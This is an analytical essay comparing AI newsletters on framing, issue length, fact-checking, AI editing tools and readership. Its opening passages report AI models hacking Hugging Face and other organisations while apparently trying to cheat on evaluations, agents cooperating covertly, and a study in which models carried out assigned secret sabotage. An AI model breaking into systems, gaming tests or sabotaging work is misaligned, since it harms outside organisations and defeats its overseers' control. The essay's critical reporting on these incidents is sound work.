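| Headline | "OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation" | "OpenAI and Anthropic Models Escape Internal Testing and Hack Companies" | "What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us" |
| First sentence | Calls the incident "a rather dramatic escalation" | Gives the date on which Hugging Face announced an autonomous cyberattack | Reports that more unwanted hacks by AI models came to light that week |
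| Cause named | Training that leaves models misaligned | Models trying to cheat on a test, which CAIS calls misalignment | Poor testing practices, and models that defy their developers' intentions |
| Remedy urged | Fix the training or stop; make companies report internal incidents | Slow AI development deliberately | Better monitoring and shutdown during tests; action by governments |
| Uncertainty stated | How many other break-ins nobody noticed or disclosed; how to fix the training | Damage "appears to have been limited"; secure containment will "likely take years" | Whether the models thought they were in a simulation |

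Mowshowitz wrote a plain headline and put his verdict in the first sentence, while CAIS put its verdict in the headline and began with a plain sentence. All three treated the incident as more than a security lapse, but they recommended different things. Only Hashim began with how companies and governments run their tests, and he called it unacceptable for them to harm outsiders, by accident or otherwise. That week's briefing summarized his article as a call to solve alignment before training more powerful systems, but the article only implies that remedy.

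The word "escape" made CAIS's account of Anthropic's cases misleading. Hashim explained that only the Hugging Face case involved a model breaking out. In Anthropic's cases, an outside testing firm had given the models internet access by mistake. CAIS could probably have known this, because a spokesperson quoted in *Transformer*'s briefing that week said Anthropic had disclosed the problem the week before. The models did go on to break into three organisations, but someone who read only CAIS's account would think they had first broken out of their containment. The *Washington Post* preferred the word "leak", which fits these cases well.

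Ahmed (2026), an editorial director at *Fortune*, had a similar complaint about the phrase "going rogue". He argued that writers choose such metaphors to improve understanding but may add to the problem instead. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objected to a common reading of the incidents, that AI systems are developing minds of their own and pursuing private agendas. He pointed out that many powerful systems, including Tesla's self-driving software, match or beat people at difficult tasks without making anyone fear a revolt.

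None of the three newsletters makes the argument Newport attacks. Mowshowitz wrote that, for now, the models "only want to do the task", and he worried about how far they would go to complete it. But a newcomer who sees "escape" or "rogue" in a headline could easily come away with the reading Newport rejects.

The accounts of the models' motives also have less support than they appear to. CAIS and Hashim both reported as fact that the models were trying to get the answers to their test, without attributing this explanation to OpenAI. Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's statement, so his readers could see where the explanation came from, but then asserted that the model was "worried" about getting a bad grade. The statement described the models only as "hyperfocused on finding a solution", so the worry was his own guess, which he stated as fact.

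Follow-up coverage can fix an early account like this, but only for readers who keep up with the newsletter. The Center for AI Safety led its next issue with the OpenAI agents' covert cooperation before the attacks, and the issue after that covered two new technical reports on the Hugging Face incident.

*Import AI* covers the same danger through research. In issue 481, under a headline beginning "Uh oh!", Clark reported a Scale AI study of whether models can sabotage the AI systems they help to build. The researchers gave each model a harmless main job and a secret harmful one, and the models achieved the secret aim in 180 of 374 attempts. Clark makes clear in his summary that the researchers assigned the sabotage, though readers could not tell this from the headline. The study measured what models can do when told to misbehave, whereas at Hugging Face, according to CAIS, nobody had told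 them to. A reader who treats the two as the same kind of evidence will overestimate the evidence of spontaneous sabotage.

### Signs of weak framing

Weak framing is easiest to spot in headlines, because a reader can compare them with the report underneath. Clark headlined one item "Meta builds the hands that a superintelligence needs to take over the world". Meta had built a glove that records touch and movement, so that researchers can collect data on how people handle objects. The takeover comes from Clark's own scenario, in which a rogue AI pays people to wear the gloves. He explains at the end that he is not endorsing this future and finds it useful to ask how an AI might use any given paper. That is a fair exercise, but people who skim will see the headline and miss the explanation.

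In another headline, Clark wrote that AIs "can teach people anything", including how to get better at making biological weapons. His first sentence was much more modest, saying that AI systems helped novices do better on related tasks, but that they were "still quite ineffective" and performance varied between disciplines. Because the correction came at once, this headline probably did less harm than the one about gloves. *Transformer*'s "A secret AI framework won't work" is a stronger opinion than either, but it is less likely to mislead because it is obviously an opinion.

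A writer's treatment of opponents is harder to judge because it can vary within one post. In the Hugging Face post, Mowshowitz quoted two full paragraphs in which Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the company, argued that defenders need access to powerful open models. Mowshowitz disagreed but said he did not blame Wolf for promoting the company's approach. He also quoted Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who thought the best case was that the model had simply followed its instructions. Mowshowitz answered that a model that will do anything to carry out an instruction is the danger.

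Mowshowitz treated the investor Bill Gurley worse. He gave the size of Gurley's audience, described him as "being an idiot" and quoted three words, "Today in AI". Readers never learn what Gurley thought or why he was wrong. Mowshowitz wrote that nothing will convince people who dismiss such incidents as hype, which gave him a reason not to try. Such mockery may amuse readers who already agree, but it does not help them answer a sceptic, and it can teach them to distrust outsiders in general.

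Forecasts stated as facts are the most common fault of the three, perhaps because they sound expert. Mowshowitz wrote that treating the break-in as an infrastructure problem would "inevitably and catastrophically fail". In the same *AISN #78*, the Center for AI Safety covered an open letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The newsletter acknowledged that such models can help defenders, then stated that the balance between attack and defence "generally favors attackers". It gave an example about a released pathogen but no source for the general claim. Hugging Face's leaders had just drawn the opposite lesson from being attacked, and a reader without technical training would not have known about the dispute.

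Some of these predictions came true quickly. CAIS warned on 4 August that more models might get loose, and within days Transformer reported on incidents at Meta and, less certainly, at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But readers couldn't tell in advance which unhedged statements rested on good evidence. Clark's June prediction of how well models would do on the coding test FrontierCode is more useful because it gives a number and a date, so readers will be able to check it.

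## Deciding how long an issue should be

The four newsletters take very different amounts of time to read. Two weeks of the *AI Safety Newsletter* takes about ten minutes, while two weeks of everything on *Don't Worry About the Vase* takes more than six hours.

### How long the issues are

The best count of Mowshowitz's output is in a 2026 guide to AI sources by another newsletter writer, who spends several hours a day keeping up with AI. *Who I Follow* reports 11 posts on his blog in the first half of April, totaling about 97,000 words, roughly the length of a novel. That is one post every weekday, averaging about 8,800 words.

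A total of 97,000 words over 15 days is about 45,000 a week. Adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, by a common estimate, so an average reader would need three hours and ten minutes a week to read it all. Someone who read only the numbered AI update would need about 37 minutes if it were average length, though it is probably longer. April was also a busy month because Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos.

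Mowshowitz used to write less. In 2023 he said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, that he had written more than 10,000 words a week since starting the AI updates. That number isn't strictly comparable with the April figure, which covers the whole blog, but *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 episode of the same podcast, puts his output at five or more long posts a week.

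The running times of CAIS's audio narrations give a fair idea of how long its newsletter issues are. The narration of Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks's *AISN #79* (2026) lasts 12 minutes 17 seconds. Those of Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #81* (2026) and *AISN #86* (2026) last 14 minutes 43 seconds and 15 minutes 30 seconds. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary pace for a narrator, these issues have about 1,800 to 2,300 words.

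The narrations of five Center for AI Safety (CAIS) issues from May to July 2025 lasted only seven to nine minutes each. Unless the narration has slowed down, a typical issue has since grown by roughly two-thirds, even though CAIS was already publishing about once a fortnight.

For the other two newsletters, the number of items or sections gives a rougher idea of length.

| Newsletter | What the figure counts | Length |
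|---|---|---|
| *Don't Worry About the Vase* | Words in all 11 posts, 1–15 April 2026 | About 97,000, or 45,000 a week |
| *AI Safety Newsletter* | Narration time of issues 79, 81 and 86 | 12 to 15½ minutes, or roughly 1,800 to 2,300 words |
| *Import AI* | Items in issues 460, 461 and 482 | 13, or four to five an issue, most with several paragraphs each, plus a short story |
| *Transformer*'s briefing | Sections in the issue of 19 June 2026 | 12, most of them lists of items with a sentence or two each |

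*Import AI* sometimes departs from its usual format. In *Import AI 458*, Clark replaced the research items with a story about a benign singularity and a long essay developed from a lecture he gave in Oxford.

In 2024 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed everything he read each day and wrote that Mowshowitz's blog easily took him 12 hours a week. That is almost four times the estimate above, even though Aaronson says he reads unusually quickly. At 238 words a minute, he would have read more than 170,000 words a week, far more than Mowshowitz published even in April 2026, a busy month.

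Links probably explain much of the difference. Aaronson wrote that much of what he read led him to other articles and threads, some of which took hours to read, and Mowshowitz's posts are full of links. The three-hour estimate assumes that a reader reads straight through without opening a paper or stopping to think about an argument.

Aaronson's figure is also rough, since it comes from a half-joking confession about how he misspends his time. He estimated that he read for eight hours a day, every day, so Mowshowitz took up about a fifth of his reading time, nearly twice as much as *The Washington Post*. Still, an editor estimating how long an issue takes to read should count the links readers will need to open as well as the words.

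### The case for length

Mowshowitz told Labenz that he wants his update to be a one-stop shop, where someone who ignored AI all week could find out what mattered and click through to anything that needed more attention. He also wants to explain his thinking, so that over months readers come to understand AI well enough to reach their own conclusions. A list of events would meet the first aim, but explaining his thinking takes far more space.

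He has also found that a good short piece takes him much more work per word than a long one, and often more work in total, because he struggles over every word to fit everything in. But the journalist Timothy Lee has argued that a good 2,000-word article takes far more than four times the work of a good 500-word one.

They may be thinking of different kinds of writing. In a long article with a single argument, each new part can require changes to the others. Adding a twentieth item to a digest doesn't make the first nineteen harder to write, so Mowshowitz's claim is more plausible for his weekly posts than for an essay or a book.

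The number of people behind the shorter newsletters fits his view. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a single *Transformer* briefing, has three names on its byline, and CAIS credits two or three writers on a fortnightly issue that takes ten minutes to read. Mowshowitz writes his posts himself. Bylines don't show how many hours anyone worked, but he could hardly condense five long posts a week without getting help or covering less.

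Mowshowitz expects most readers to skip some passages, but he includes them because the argument needs them or because someone may later want the details. A post can even be useful mainly as something to link to as evidence that its author has done the work, whether or not anyone clicks.

He has also pointed out that it takes about a minute to reject an unwanted article, while a good one can be worth an hour. Readers of a short post on X have nearly finished it by the time they know whether they wanted it. By the same reasoning, readers can easily skip a long section under a clear heading, but they usually have to read a one-sentence item to find out that it doesn't interest them. An unwanted sentence takes only a few seconds to read, so this matters only when there are a great many of them.

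Mowshowitz's argument against middling lengths is weaker. He guesses that writers should either cut a piece as far as they can or include everything, because anything in between is neither quick nor complete. But *Import AI* is in between, and *Who I Follow* praises Clark for examining a few papers or topics closely each week instead of trying to be comprehensive. An editor can keep an issue to a moderate length by covering fewer items in the same depth. Mowshowitz's own goal for roundups on subjects other than AI is also moderate, at most about 5,000 words, or 21 minutes of reading.

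### The case for a sentence on each item

Hashim told Filan that he aimed for his digest to be as comprehensive and as fast as possible, so he gave most items only about a sentence and wrote a little more about the bigger stories. He thought a few words on a smaller story could tell readers more or less what they needed to know, and anyone who wanted more could follow the link.

He and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about how much of each story a reader needs. Sometimes one sentence is enough. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, a briefing from July 2026, reported in 20 words that New York's governor had signed a one-year moratorium on building data centres larger than 50 megawatts. Readers learned who had acted, what the order did, how long it would last and which projects it affected, and few people outside New York would need to know more that week.

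Other facts are puzzling without an explanation. The 30 October briefing by Hashim and colleagues opened with the news that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, with revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. This was accurate, but a reader would wonder how a company could lose about five times as much as it took in.

A newsletter with brief items can still cover a wide range of news. *Who I Follow* recommends *Transformer* for its breadth, saying it often includes news that many of the author's other sources miss. A short digest is also easier to finish, and people who finish it know which stories it left out, whereas someone who skims 9,000 words can't tell whether a story was missing or they skipped it.

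The time a short digest saves depends on how many links its readers open. A policy adviser who opens five articles may spend longer on them than on Mowshowitz's excerpts from the same five, which can be long enough that readers don't need the originals. Hashim's approach works best for people who want to know about nearly everything and already have a way to look into the few subjects they work on.

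### What length costs

*Who I Follow* picks Mowshowitz as the source to keep if limited to one, but it also makes the clearest complaint about him. It calls his output "staggeringly prolific" and names this as his "one huge downside". Its author reads all of it but advises everyone else to skim for the interesting parts. Aaronson mentioned the 12 hours while praising what he read.

Neither of them gave up reading, and people who do give up because the posts are too long rarely write an essay about it, so these complaints probably understate the problem. Another reader posted an account of trying to keep up with AI news. They had subscribed to far too many newsletters, did not reliably read even those that seemed essential, and got through about a fifth of the articles they saved for later. They seldom missed a big story, but guessed that they missed several things each week that they would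 have liked to know. The account was about newsletters in general, but long ones make such a backlog grow faster.

Mowshowitz's traffic suggests that most of his readers are regulars. He has said that his most popular posts never get twice the views of a typical one, and that his least popular, on AI alignment or policy, get at most 30% fewer. If many people came for one post and left, views would vary more. The length of his posts may not be the reason for this steady audience, since any specialised blog might have one. Views also don't show how far people read.

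Mowshowitz worries about this less than another editor might, because he thinks his ideas mostly spread when someone else quotes or repackages them. If so, a thorough post can influence people who would never open it. But an editor who relies on other people to shorten a post can't control what they keep, and Mowshowitz expects the public to end up with a simplified and garbled version.

Long issues are hardest for newcomers, because skimming depends on knowing which names matter, which disputes are old and which claims are surprising. A new reader has to read through arguments that a regular reader would recognize and skip. *AISN* suits beginners partly because it is short enough to read in full.

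A long issue can also hide important items, especially in email. Gmail cuts off messages larger than about 102 kilobytes and gives a link to the rest. Mowshowitz has said that his posts passed this limit long ago. His sections on alignment come late in the weekly post, so a subscriber who reads in Gmail and doesn't click the link may miss them.

Mistakes are probably also harder to find in a long issue. Readers choose different parts, so fewer of them see any given claim, and those who do may be reading too fast to question it. Nearly everyone who opens a ten-minute newsletter will see a wrong date in it. If the same mistake is 7,000 words into a roundup, perhaps only a few readers who know the subject will see it, though they are often the people best able to correct it.

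### Contents lists, bold type and splitting

Mowshowitz's main aid to skimming is his linked table of contents. In *AI #193* (5 November 2026), some of the descriptions beside the headings were useful summaries. The one for "Cyber Lack of Security", for example, said that the AI model GLM 5.3 was able to compromise the Firefox browser. Others were closer to jokes, such as "Not if you can't use it", the full description for "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility".

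A week later, the contents list in *AI #194* (2026) had headings without descriptions. Regular readers know that "Huh, Upgrades" covers new features and "On Your Marks" covers benchmarks, but a newcomer would have to guess. In the introduction, he mentioned that he was about to give a talk in Washington on how to keep up with AI in limited time.

Bold type helps if the writer uses it sparingly. Among the first ten entries in the contents list of *AI #193*, only "The Hackening", about the theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, was in bold. A reader with five minutes could go straight to that entry, but someone interested in education or copyright would still have to look through the whole list.

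Mowshowitz also tells readers what they can skip. In the introduction to *AI #193*, he linked to a separate post on changes to OpenAI's Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave) and called it "for diehards only". This is more useful than another bold heading because it lets readers skip several thousand words. Few writers do this, perhaps because they don't like telling people that their work is optional.

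He thinks writers should split a post that argues for something only where each part can stand on its own. If nobody would want to read or link to the first part without the second, the writer should publish them together, however long the result. A book-length work needs chapters in any case, but he wouldn't consider dividing anything under 10,000 words this way, and would seriously consider it only at around 20,000.

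He is more willing to split roundups, especially when each part would have a clearer theme, which makes sense because the items in a roundup seldom depend on one another. For the same reason, he aims for 5,000 words in roundups not about AI, but he has not set a similar limit for the AI posts, which have the most news to cover.

In *AI #194* he found a good compromise. He gave each of the week's three big stories its own post, then opened the numbered update with three sections whose titles began "Briefly on". People who read only the update still got the week's main news, such as the main points about the new Claude model, without opening the full review.

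Splitting an issue into several posts makes each one more manageable but doesn't reduce the total length, and can increase it, because each post needs its own introduction and some repetition. Mowshowitz's 11 posts in early April came to 97,000 words, and a reader had to decide 11 times whether to open one. An editor who wants to save readers time has to leave things out or shorten them.

### Audio and AI summaries

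Audio lets people follow the news while walking or washing up. CAIS offers its newsletter free on Spotify and Apple Podcasts. A 15-minute episode fits easily into a commute, but 45,000 words would take about five hours to narrate at 150 words a minute, compared with about three hours to read. Listening at double speed would take two and a half hours.

Whether audio helps depends on the listener. Labenz told Mowshowitz that he could follow nearly anything at double speed and that he had less time in front of a screen than time to listen. Mowshowitz can manage only about 1.3 times normal speed for complicated arguments, and he reads a transcript at least twice as fast as he can listen. He told Labenz that it seemed absurd to him for anyone to listen to his writing when they could read it.

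He also had a practical reason. When reading, he can slow down for difficult passages and speed up through easy ones, while a recording keeps playing as he thinks. Audio is also harder to skip through because a listener can't glance down the page to see what comes next. It therefore suits a short newsletter that people mean to hear in full better than a long one they are supposed to skim.

Readers can also ask an AI model for a summary. In the 2023 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz said models were very bad at summarising the things he wrote about. Today's models are far better and can reduce a 9,000-word post to a page in seconds.

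Even a good summary involves a second round of selection. The model has to choose which of Mowshowitz's points to include, usually without information about what the reader has already heard or needs for work. It will tend to keep his conclusions and drop his reasoning, though he considers the reasoning one of the newsletter's main purposes. It may also misattribute statements in his chains of quotations.

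A reader can avoid much of this by asking the model to find passages instead of summarising them. Someone who works on export controls, for example, could ask which sections of the week's posts mention chips and then read those sections as Mowshowitz wrote them. The reader with the backlog of newsletters also avoided summaries, by building an app that gathered every link to a post on X from a set of favourite newsletters into one feed. Both methods save time and still let people read the original text, but they work best for people who already know what they are looking for.

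## Checking facts, correcting errors and using AI tools

Most facts in a digest come from somebody else's report, so checking an item usually means opening the original and seeing whether it supports what the digest says. An editor with dozens of items and a deadline can't do that equally well for all of them. Mowshowitz and *Transformer* have both published rules on accuracy, which differ at almost every step.

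### What the writers promise

On the About page of Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz says he cannot fully check everything because of the resources checking takes, his decision to keep the blog free, and the "speed premium", his name for the value of publishing quickly. He expects some errors of fact and logic and isn't sure whether he makes "too many or too few". A weekly writer could make too few, because avoiding every error would probably take hours that his readers would rather he spent on news.

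His readers help with the checking by pointing out mistakes in the comments. He tries to fix these quickly in the web version, but by then the email has gone out. He warns subscribers that such corrections are common and that the website may be more accurate than the email. He does not promise to mark these changes. He is willing to run a correction in a later post if the error matters to the person who complains about it.

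Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, last updated in September 2025, commits the staff to noting what they corrected and when, for any error larger than a typo. If a significant error went out by email, they also put the correction in a later issue, which reaches readers who don't return to the original page.

Broadcasters have similar rules. PBS's *Issuing corrections* requires producers at the American public broadcaster to correct errors in a way that is "abundantly clear to the audience". PBS cites a 2018 survey in which 86% of respondents called quick, open correction very important in deciding whether to trust a news organisation. *Transformer*'s policy meets the PBS standard, which rules out unmarked fixes on a web page.

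Checks before publication are harder to compare. *Transformer*'s managing editor, Jasper Jackson, edits the work of staff and freelancers, so a second person can read a piece before it goes out. The standards mention a "rigorous fact-checking and editing process" but don't describe its steps, and none of the six people on the staff page is a dedicated fact-checker.

PBS generally wants at least two authoritative, independent sources on the record before a programme includes breaking news or a controversial claim. Few digest items would meet this standard, because most rely on a single link. Mowshowitz's chains of quotations can hide the problem, because five people discussing a company's announcement may all have learned about it from that announcement and so count as only one source.

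Clark doesn't mention fact-checking, corrections or AI tools on the Substack page for *Import AI* or on the *About* page of his own website. He gives an email address, but only paying subscribers can comment on posts. Free subscribers who find a mistake have to write to him privately, so other readers won't see the objection.

Clark opened *Import AI 387* by explaining that it was shorter than usual because he preferred to keep to his weekly schedule. This is a sensible way to handle a short week. He didn't give accuracy as a reason, but an editor who covers fewer items has more time to check each one.

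In its feed, CAIS describes the AI Safety Newsletter only as "The latest news on AI Safety" and doesn't say how the writers check or correct it. Each issue names two or three writers, who have two weeks between issues, so they ought to catch more mistakes than a writer working alone. But they missed the mistake in the August headline, which said that Anthropic's models had "escaped" testing.

### Edited quotations and private conversations

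Mowshowitz's rules for quotations are especially important because much of his digest consists of other people's words. He marks omissions with an ellipsis and sometimes puts a paraphrase in square brackets where a quotation would be confusing out of context. He also corrects obvious typos and capitalisation, adds or removes paragraph breaks, and turns some passages into numbered lists. He says he edits for length and readability while keeping the relevant context, and that these changes will "typically be unmarked".

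Most of these edits are harmless and make the posts easier to read. But a numbered list can make a hasty post on X look like a considered argument, and readers can't tell whether Mowshowitz or the person he is quoting added the numbers. The rules also leave it unclear whether every cut gets an ellipsis. Mowshowitz advises readers to check the original where it matters, which is good advice for anyone copying a quotation from his newsletter into a memo or a paper.

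Mowshowitz and *Transformer* also treat their sources differently. Mowshowitz lets people declare a remark off the record after making it, as long as he hasn't already published it. If he thinks someone meant to speak in confidence but forgot to say so, he asks. He also tries not to reveal secrets through what he leaves out.

At *Transformer*, conversations are on the record unless both sides agree otherwise beforehand. Reporters don't let sources approve quotations or see drafts, though they may check technical details with them. They also promise to contact any person or company they criticise before publishing, and to reflect any relevant reply fairly. Mowshowitz invites people who are unhappy with his coverage to write to him after publication.

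People probably tell Mowshowitz things that they wouldn't tell a reporter, which helps him avoid saying anything false. But a source can also take back an embarrassing remark without readers ever learning of it. *Transformer*'s rules protect readers better in that case. They also help catch some errors earlier, because a company that hears a false accusation before publication can object to it.

### When events overtake a judgement

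A corrections policy covers factual errors, but digest writers also make judgements about who is winning or what will happen next, and these can be wrong even when every fact in the item is right.

In the summer of 2025, AI safety groups opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US Senate was considering. On 29 June, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on child safety and the use of creators' likenesses. The next day Hashim wrote on Twitter that the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight". Within 24 hours Blackburn had abandoned the deal, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

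Hashim led that Friday's briefing, Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* (2025), with this story. He quoted his own remark, wrote "Oops", and admitted that he had misjudged the fight. He then recounted day by day how the deal had collapsed. On Sunday night the legal research group LawAI had found that the compromise might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. On Monday advocacy groups took this analysis to Senate leaders, while the conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis reportedly phoned Blackburn's office. So the analysis that helped defeat the deal already existed when Hashim posted his remark, though few people may have seen it.

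After the apology he partly defended his original view. He argued that opponents of the technology industry had won, and that AI safety itself had not gained much. He had some evidence for this. Blackburn had accepted the compromise when she thought it exempted child safety, and many of the groups fighting the moratorium cared mainly about harms to children and other near-term problems. He also bet that a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks would have passed, though nobody can test this.

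This was a good correction in most respects. He put it at the top of the issue and gave readers his exact words, the outcome and the reasons for it in one place. The defence is less satisfying, because a writer who credits each victory to someone else can go on believing that his side always loses. But he had given readers enough information to notice this themselves.

The weekly schedule also helped. Hashim made his mistake on Twitter on a Monday, and by Friday he knew how the story had ended. If he had sent the briefing that Monday afternoon, thousands of people might have read only the wrong judgement. Waiting a few days delays the news, but it can improve accuracy as much as a fact-checker can when a story is still developing.

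### AI as an editor

In November 2025 Mowshowitz used AI for almost none of his writing. He found that models had terrible taste and presented bad suggestions confidently, and he worried that they would make his style more generic. He did use AI for supporting tasks. An AI model had written him a browser extension that built his tables of contents, filled in links and tidied the capitalisation of quotations. He also had a chatbot that searched his old posts to check whether he had already covered a subject, and a tool that turned images into text.

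He also thought he should always ask a model to look for errors. Its spelling and grammar corrections were usually right, and its factual corrections were less reliable but still worth checking. He tried this on one post with two models, and the post improved, though he wasn't sure the improvement justified the time.

By August 2026 he had changed his mind, telling Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that AI editing had become good enough to use. He said he now gave his finished posts to Claude Fable or sometimes Claude Opus. He asks the model to point out typos, conceptual errors, facts he needs to check, gaps, weak passages and points where it disagrees. One reader told him it felt strange to read his posts without typos. He still writes everything himself, and said he would do so even if a model could imitate him, because writing is how he thinks.

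The editing takes about half an hour, split evenly between waiting for the model and making the changes. He has said he can generally write a post in three hours if he already knows what he wants to say, so the check adds about a sixth to that time. In the week before the interview, he skipped it for one post because he thought speed mattered more, and was glad afterwards. He pointed out that while a writer spends half an hour on edits, new events can require more edits, and the post may never go out.

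He dropped one model, OpenAI's Sol, because it would report an error with 99% confidence and be wrong at least half the time. An editor could tolerate many false alarms from a model that separated its guesses from its firm findings, but Sol's stated confidence didn't help decide which warnings to check first.

AI editors also have trouble with recent events, which is a problem for a newsletter about the past week. Models are trained on text that ends at some date, and they don't always search for what has happened since. Mowshowitz complained of having to tell Fable for the fifth time that xAI had merged with SpaceX. A model with outdated information will flag true news as false, and it may accept a false report that fits its training data.

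Labenz gave his model a collection of the posts he had liked on X to bring it up to date with the news. Mowshowitz thought this might be brilliant but saw two drawbacks. A model given everything the writer has read won't flag passages that would confuse an ordinary reader. Its assessments will also be less independent, so if the writer's favourite sources are wrong, the model will probably repeat their errors.

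*Transformer* allows AI a larger role than Mowshowitz does. Its staff use AI tools for research, drafting and editing, and it promises in its standards that the results go through the same checks as everything else. Poynter, a journalism institute, says publishers should tell readers exactly how they used AI in a piece and how a human verified it. *Transformer*'s general statement partly follows this advice, but readers can't tell from it which lines in a briefing AI first drafted.

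### Digests that software drafts

In August 2023 a programmer called Hamish tried to automate a digest completely. Zoe Williams used to summarise popular posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum by hand, but had stopped. Hamish's software collected the past week's posts with more than 50 karma (a score based on readers' votes), had OpenAI's GPT-4 summarise them, and laid out the results. *GPT-powered EA/LW weekly summary* (2023) covered 32 posts, and Hamish guessed that running the model had cost about $5.

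He and his co-author, Siao, had hardly checked the summaries. They warned that GPT-4 often dropped valuable details or got the emphasis wrong, though they hadn't noticed it inventing anything. Some posts were too long for the model, so the software cut out the middle. The summary of Mowshowitz's 25th weekly AI post was three sentences long. It covered a chief executive's desire for regulation, disagreements about existential risk and GPT-4's creativity, and Amazon's and Apple's improvements to their AI, but included none of Mowshowitz's own opinions.

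GPT-4 got a finding wrong in its summary of *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), which compares predictions of how well AI would do on two tests. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, wrote that AI experts "did pretty well and better than generalist forecasters", and that the generalists had probably underpredicted progress. GPT-4 reported that both groups had underestimated it. That claim had some basis, because Steinhardt noted that the experts' forecasts for 2024 were below a more recent crowd forecast, but it obscured his main comparison. GPT-4's next sentence reported his conclusion that people should trust experts more. The two sentences are hard to reconcile, so a careful human editor would have checked the original post.

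Readers of the version that Hamish and Siao put on the EA Forum soon noticed that the software had also got some usernames wrong and left out co-authors. Those errors came from ordinary code, and the pair fixed them. A misreported finding is harder to catch, because only someone who has read the original will notice it.

In *EA and LW forums weekly summary* (2022), Williams told readers that she left out technical AI posts because she lacked the background to do them justice, whereas GPT-4 summarised posts as different as a proof in mathematical logic and a book launch. One reader of the GPT-4 digest suggested that the software should at least detect posts made up mostly of images, tables or formulas, which it could not summarise properly. The operator of gpt4_summaries, a similar experiment on LessWrong, thought that one of its summaries was especially bad because the post had images and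 covered more than one topic, as every digest does.

Today's models can read a long post in full, so nobody needs to cut out the middle. HunterJay, an engineer who posts on LessWrong, runs a daily digest that he describes as "95% AI generated". His software reads newsletters, X accounts, forums and prediction markets, then picks a top story and several others. Each morning he receives an early edition and emails his comments, which the AI tries to act on before the main edition goes out.

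Each day, the software behind his digest also reports how the stories from 30 days earlier have developed. Human editors could copy this feature, which would make them revisit every hasty judgement, including those that nobody complained about.

In *Your day in AI policy starts here*, the AI Policy Institute describes a method that uses more staff. The institute, a research and polling nonprofit concerned with superintelligence, publishes *AI Policy Daily* every weekday morning for congressional staff, reporters and others who work on AI policy. Its software gathers the news and drafts each issue. Researchers then check the facts behind every item, and editors go through the whole issue by hand. No publisher of the four older newsletters promises this much checking. The announcement includes praise from reporters but no figures on how many errors the checkers find or miss.

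The table compares the methods. The errors listed for the last two are ones that the method makes likely, rather than recorded cases.

| Digest | Work done by software | Work left to people | Errors to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz's posts, August 2026 | Listing possible errors and weak passages | Choosing, writing and judging each warning | False alarms about recent events; mistakes in posts that skip the check |
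| *GPT-powered EA/LW weekly summary*, 2023 | Choosing by votes, summarising and layout | A few spot checks | Lost details, wrong emphasis, wrong names |
| HunterJay's daily digest | Nearly everything | Comments on an early edition | Mistakes copied from other newsletters; anything one person misses |
| *AI Policy Daily* | Gathering and drafting | Checking every item and editing every issue | Stories the software never gathered; fluent sentences that a hurried checker accepts |

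Copied mistakes could become more common as more digests draw on one another. If Mowshowitz gets something wrong on Thursday and an automated digest repeats it on Friday, a reader who sees both may take the second as confirmation. Mowshowitz may correct his web page, but the copy will stay wrong unless somebody tells the automated digest's editor.

### Checking an item

An editor who can't check everything should start with the lead stories and anything that accuses a person or company of wrongdoing.

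1. Open the original source and compare it with the headline and first sentence, where exaggeration does the most harm.
2. Trace the claim back to whoever first made it. If several reports share one origin, count them as one source.
3. For breaking or disputed news, find a second independent source. If there isn't one, say in the sentence who is making the claim.
4. Compare quotations with the original after all the formatting is finished, and mark every cut.
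5. Ask an AI model for possible errors, then look up each one. Don't drop a recent fact just because the model hasn't heard of it.
6. After sending, date and explain corrections on the web page, and repeat serious ones in the next issue.
7. A month later, reread the issue for judgements that events have overturned.

A reader who wants to cite an item can do less, since only one item needs checking.

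1. Read the web version instead of the email, and look for a correction note. With Mowshowitz, the text may have changed without one.
2. Follow the link and cite the original for the fact. Cite the digest for its writer's opinion.
3. Copy any quotation from the original, with enough of the surrounding text to be sure what the speaker meant.
4. Search later issues for the same story, especially if the item appeared within a day or two of the event.
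5. If the digest gives no source and you can't find one, attribute the claim to the digest by name or leave it out.

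## Finding out who reads them

A newsletter's publisher can easily count the email addresses on its list, but learning who reads an issue takes much more work. Three of the four newsletters each have a single published audience figure, and the fourth has none.

### Subscribers, opens and readers

A subscriber count is the number of addresses that receive a newsletter. It includes people who stopped reading years ago, and it counts someone with two addresses twice. The open rate is the share of emails that recipients open. Mailing services usually estimate it by putting an invisible image in each email and recording when a device loads it. This misses readers who block images. It also records some opens that never happened, because since 2021 Apple's Mail app has offered a privacy setting that loads images automatically. Readership is the number of people who read an issue, wherever they find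 it, and nobody can count it directly.

In May 2026, CAIS listed "over 23,000 subscribers" on the sign-up page of the AI Safety Newsletter. *We're hiring a Head of Audience* (Hashim, 2026) put Transformer's subscriber count at over 11,000 in April. Clark describes *Import AI* on his personal website as "read by 70,000 people each week", but he doesn't explain how he arrived at this readership figure. Mowshowitz gives no figure on his About page. The table also includes Rohin Shah's research digest, the *Alignment Newsletter*, because Shah published his open rates.

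| Newsletter | Figure | Date | What it counts | Open rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Newsletter* | Over 23,000 | May 2026 | Subscribers | Not given |
| *Transformer* | Over 11,000 | April 2026 | Subscribers to the whole publication | Not given |
| *Import AI* | 70,000 | February 2026 | Weekly readers, by an unexplained method | Not given |
| *Don't Worry About the Vase* | Not given | | | Not given |
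| *Alignment Newsletter* | 889 | April 2019 | Subscribers | Just over 50% |
| *Alignment Newsletter* | 2,443 | 2021 | Subscribers | About 39% |

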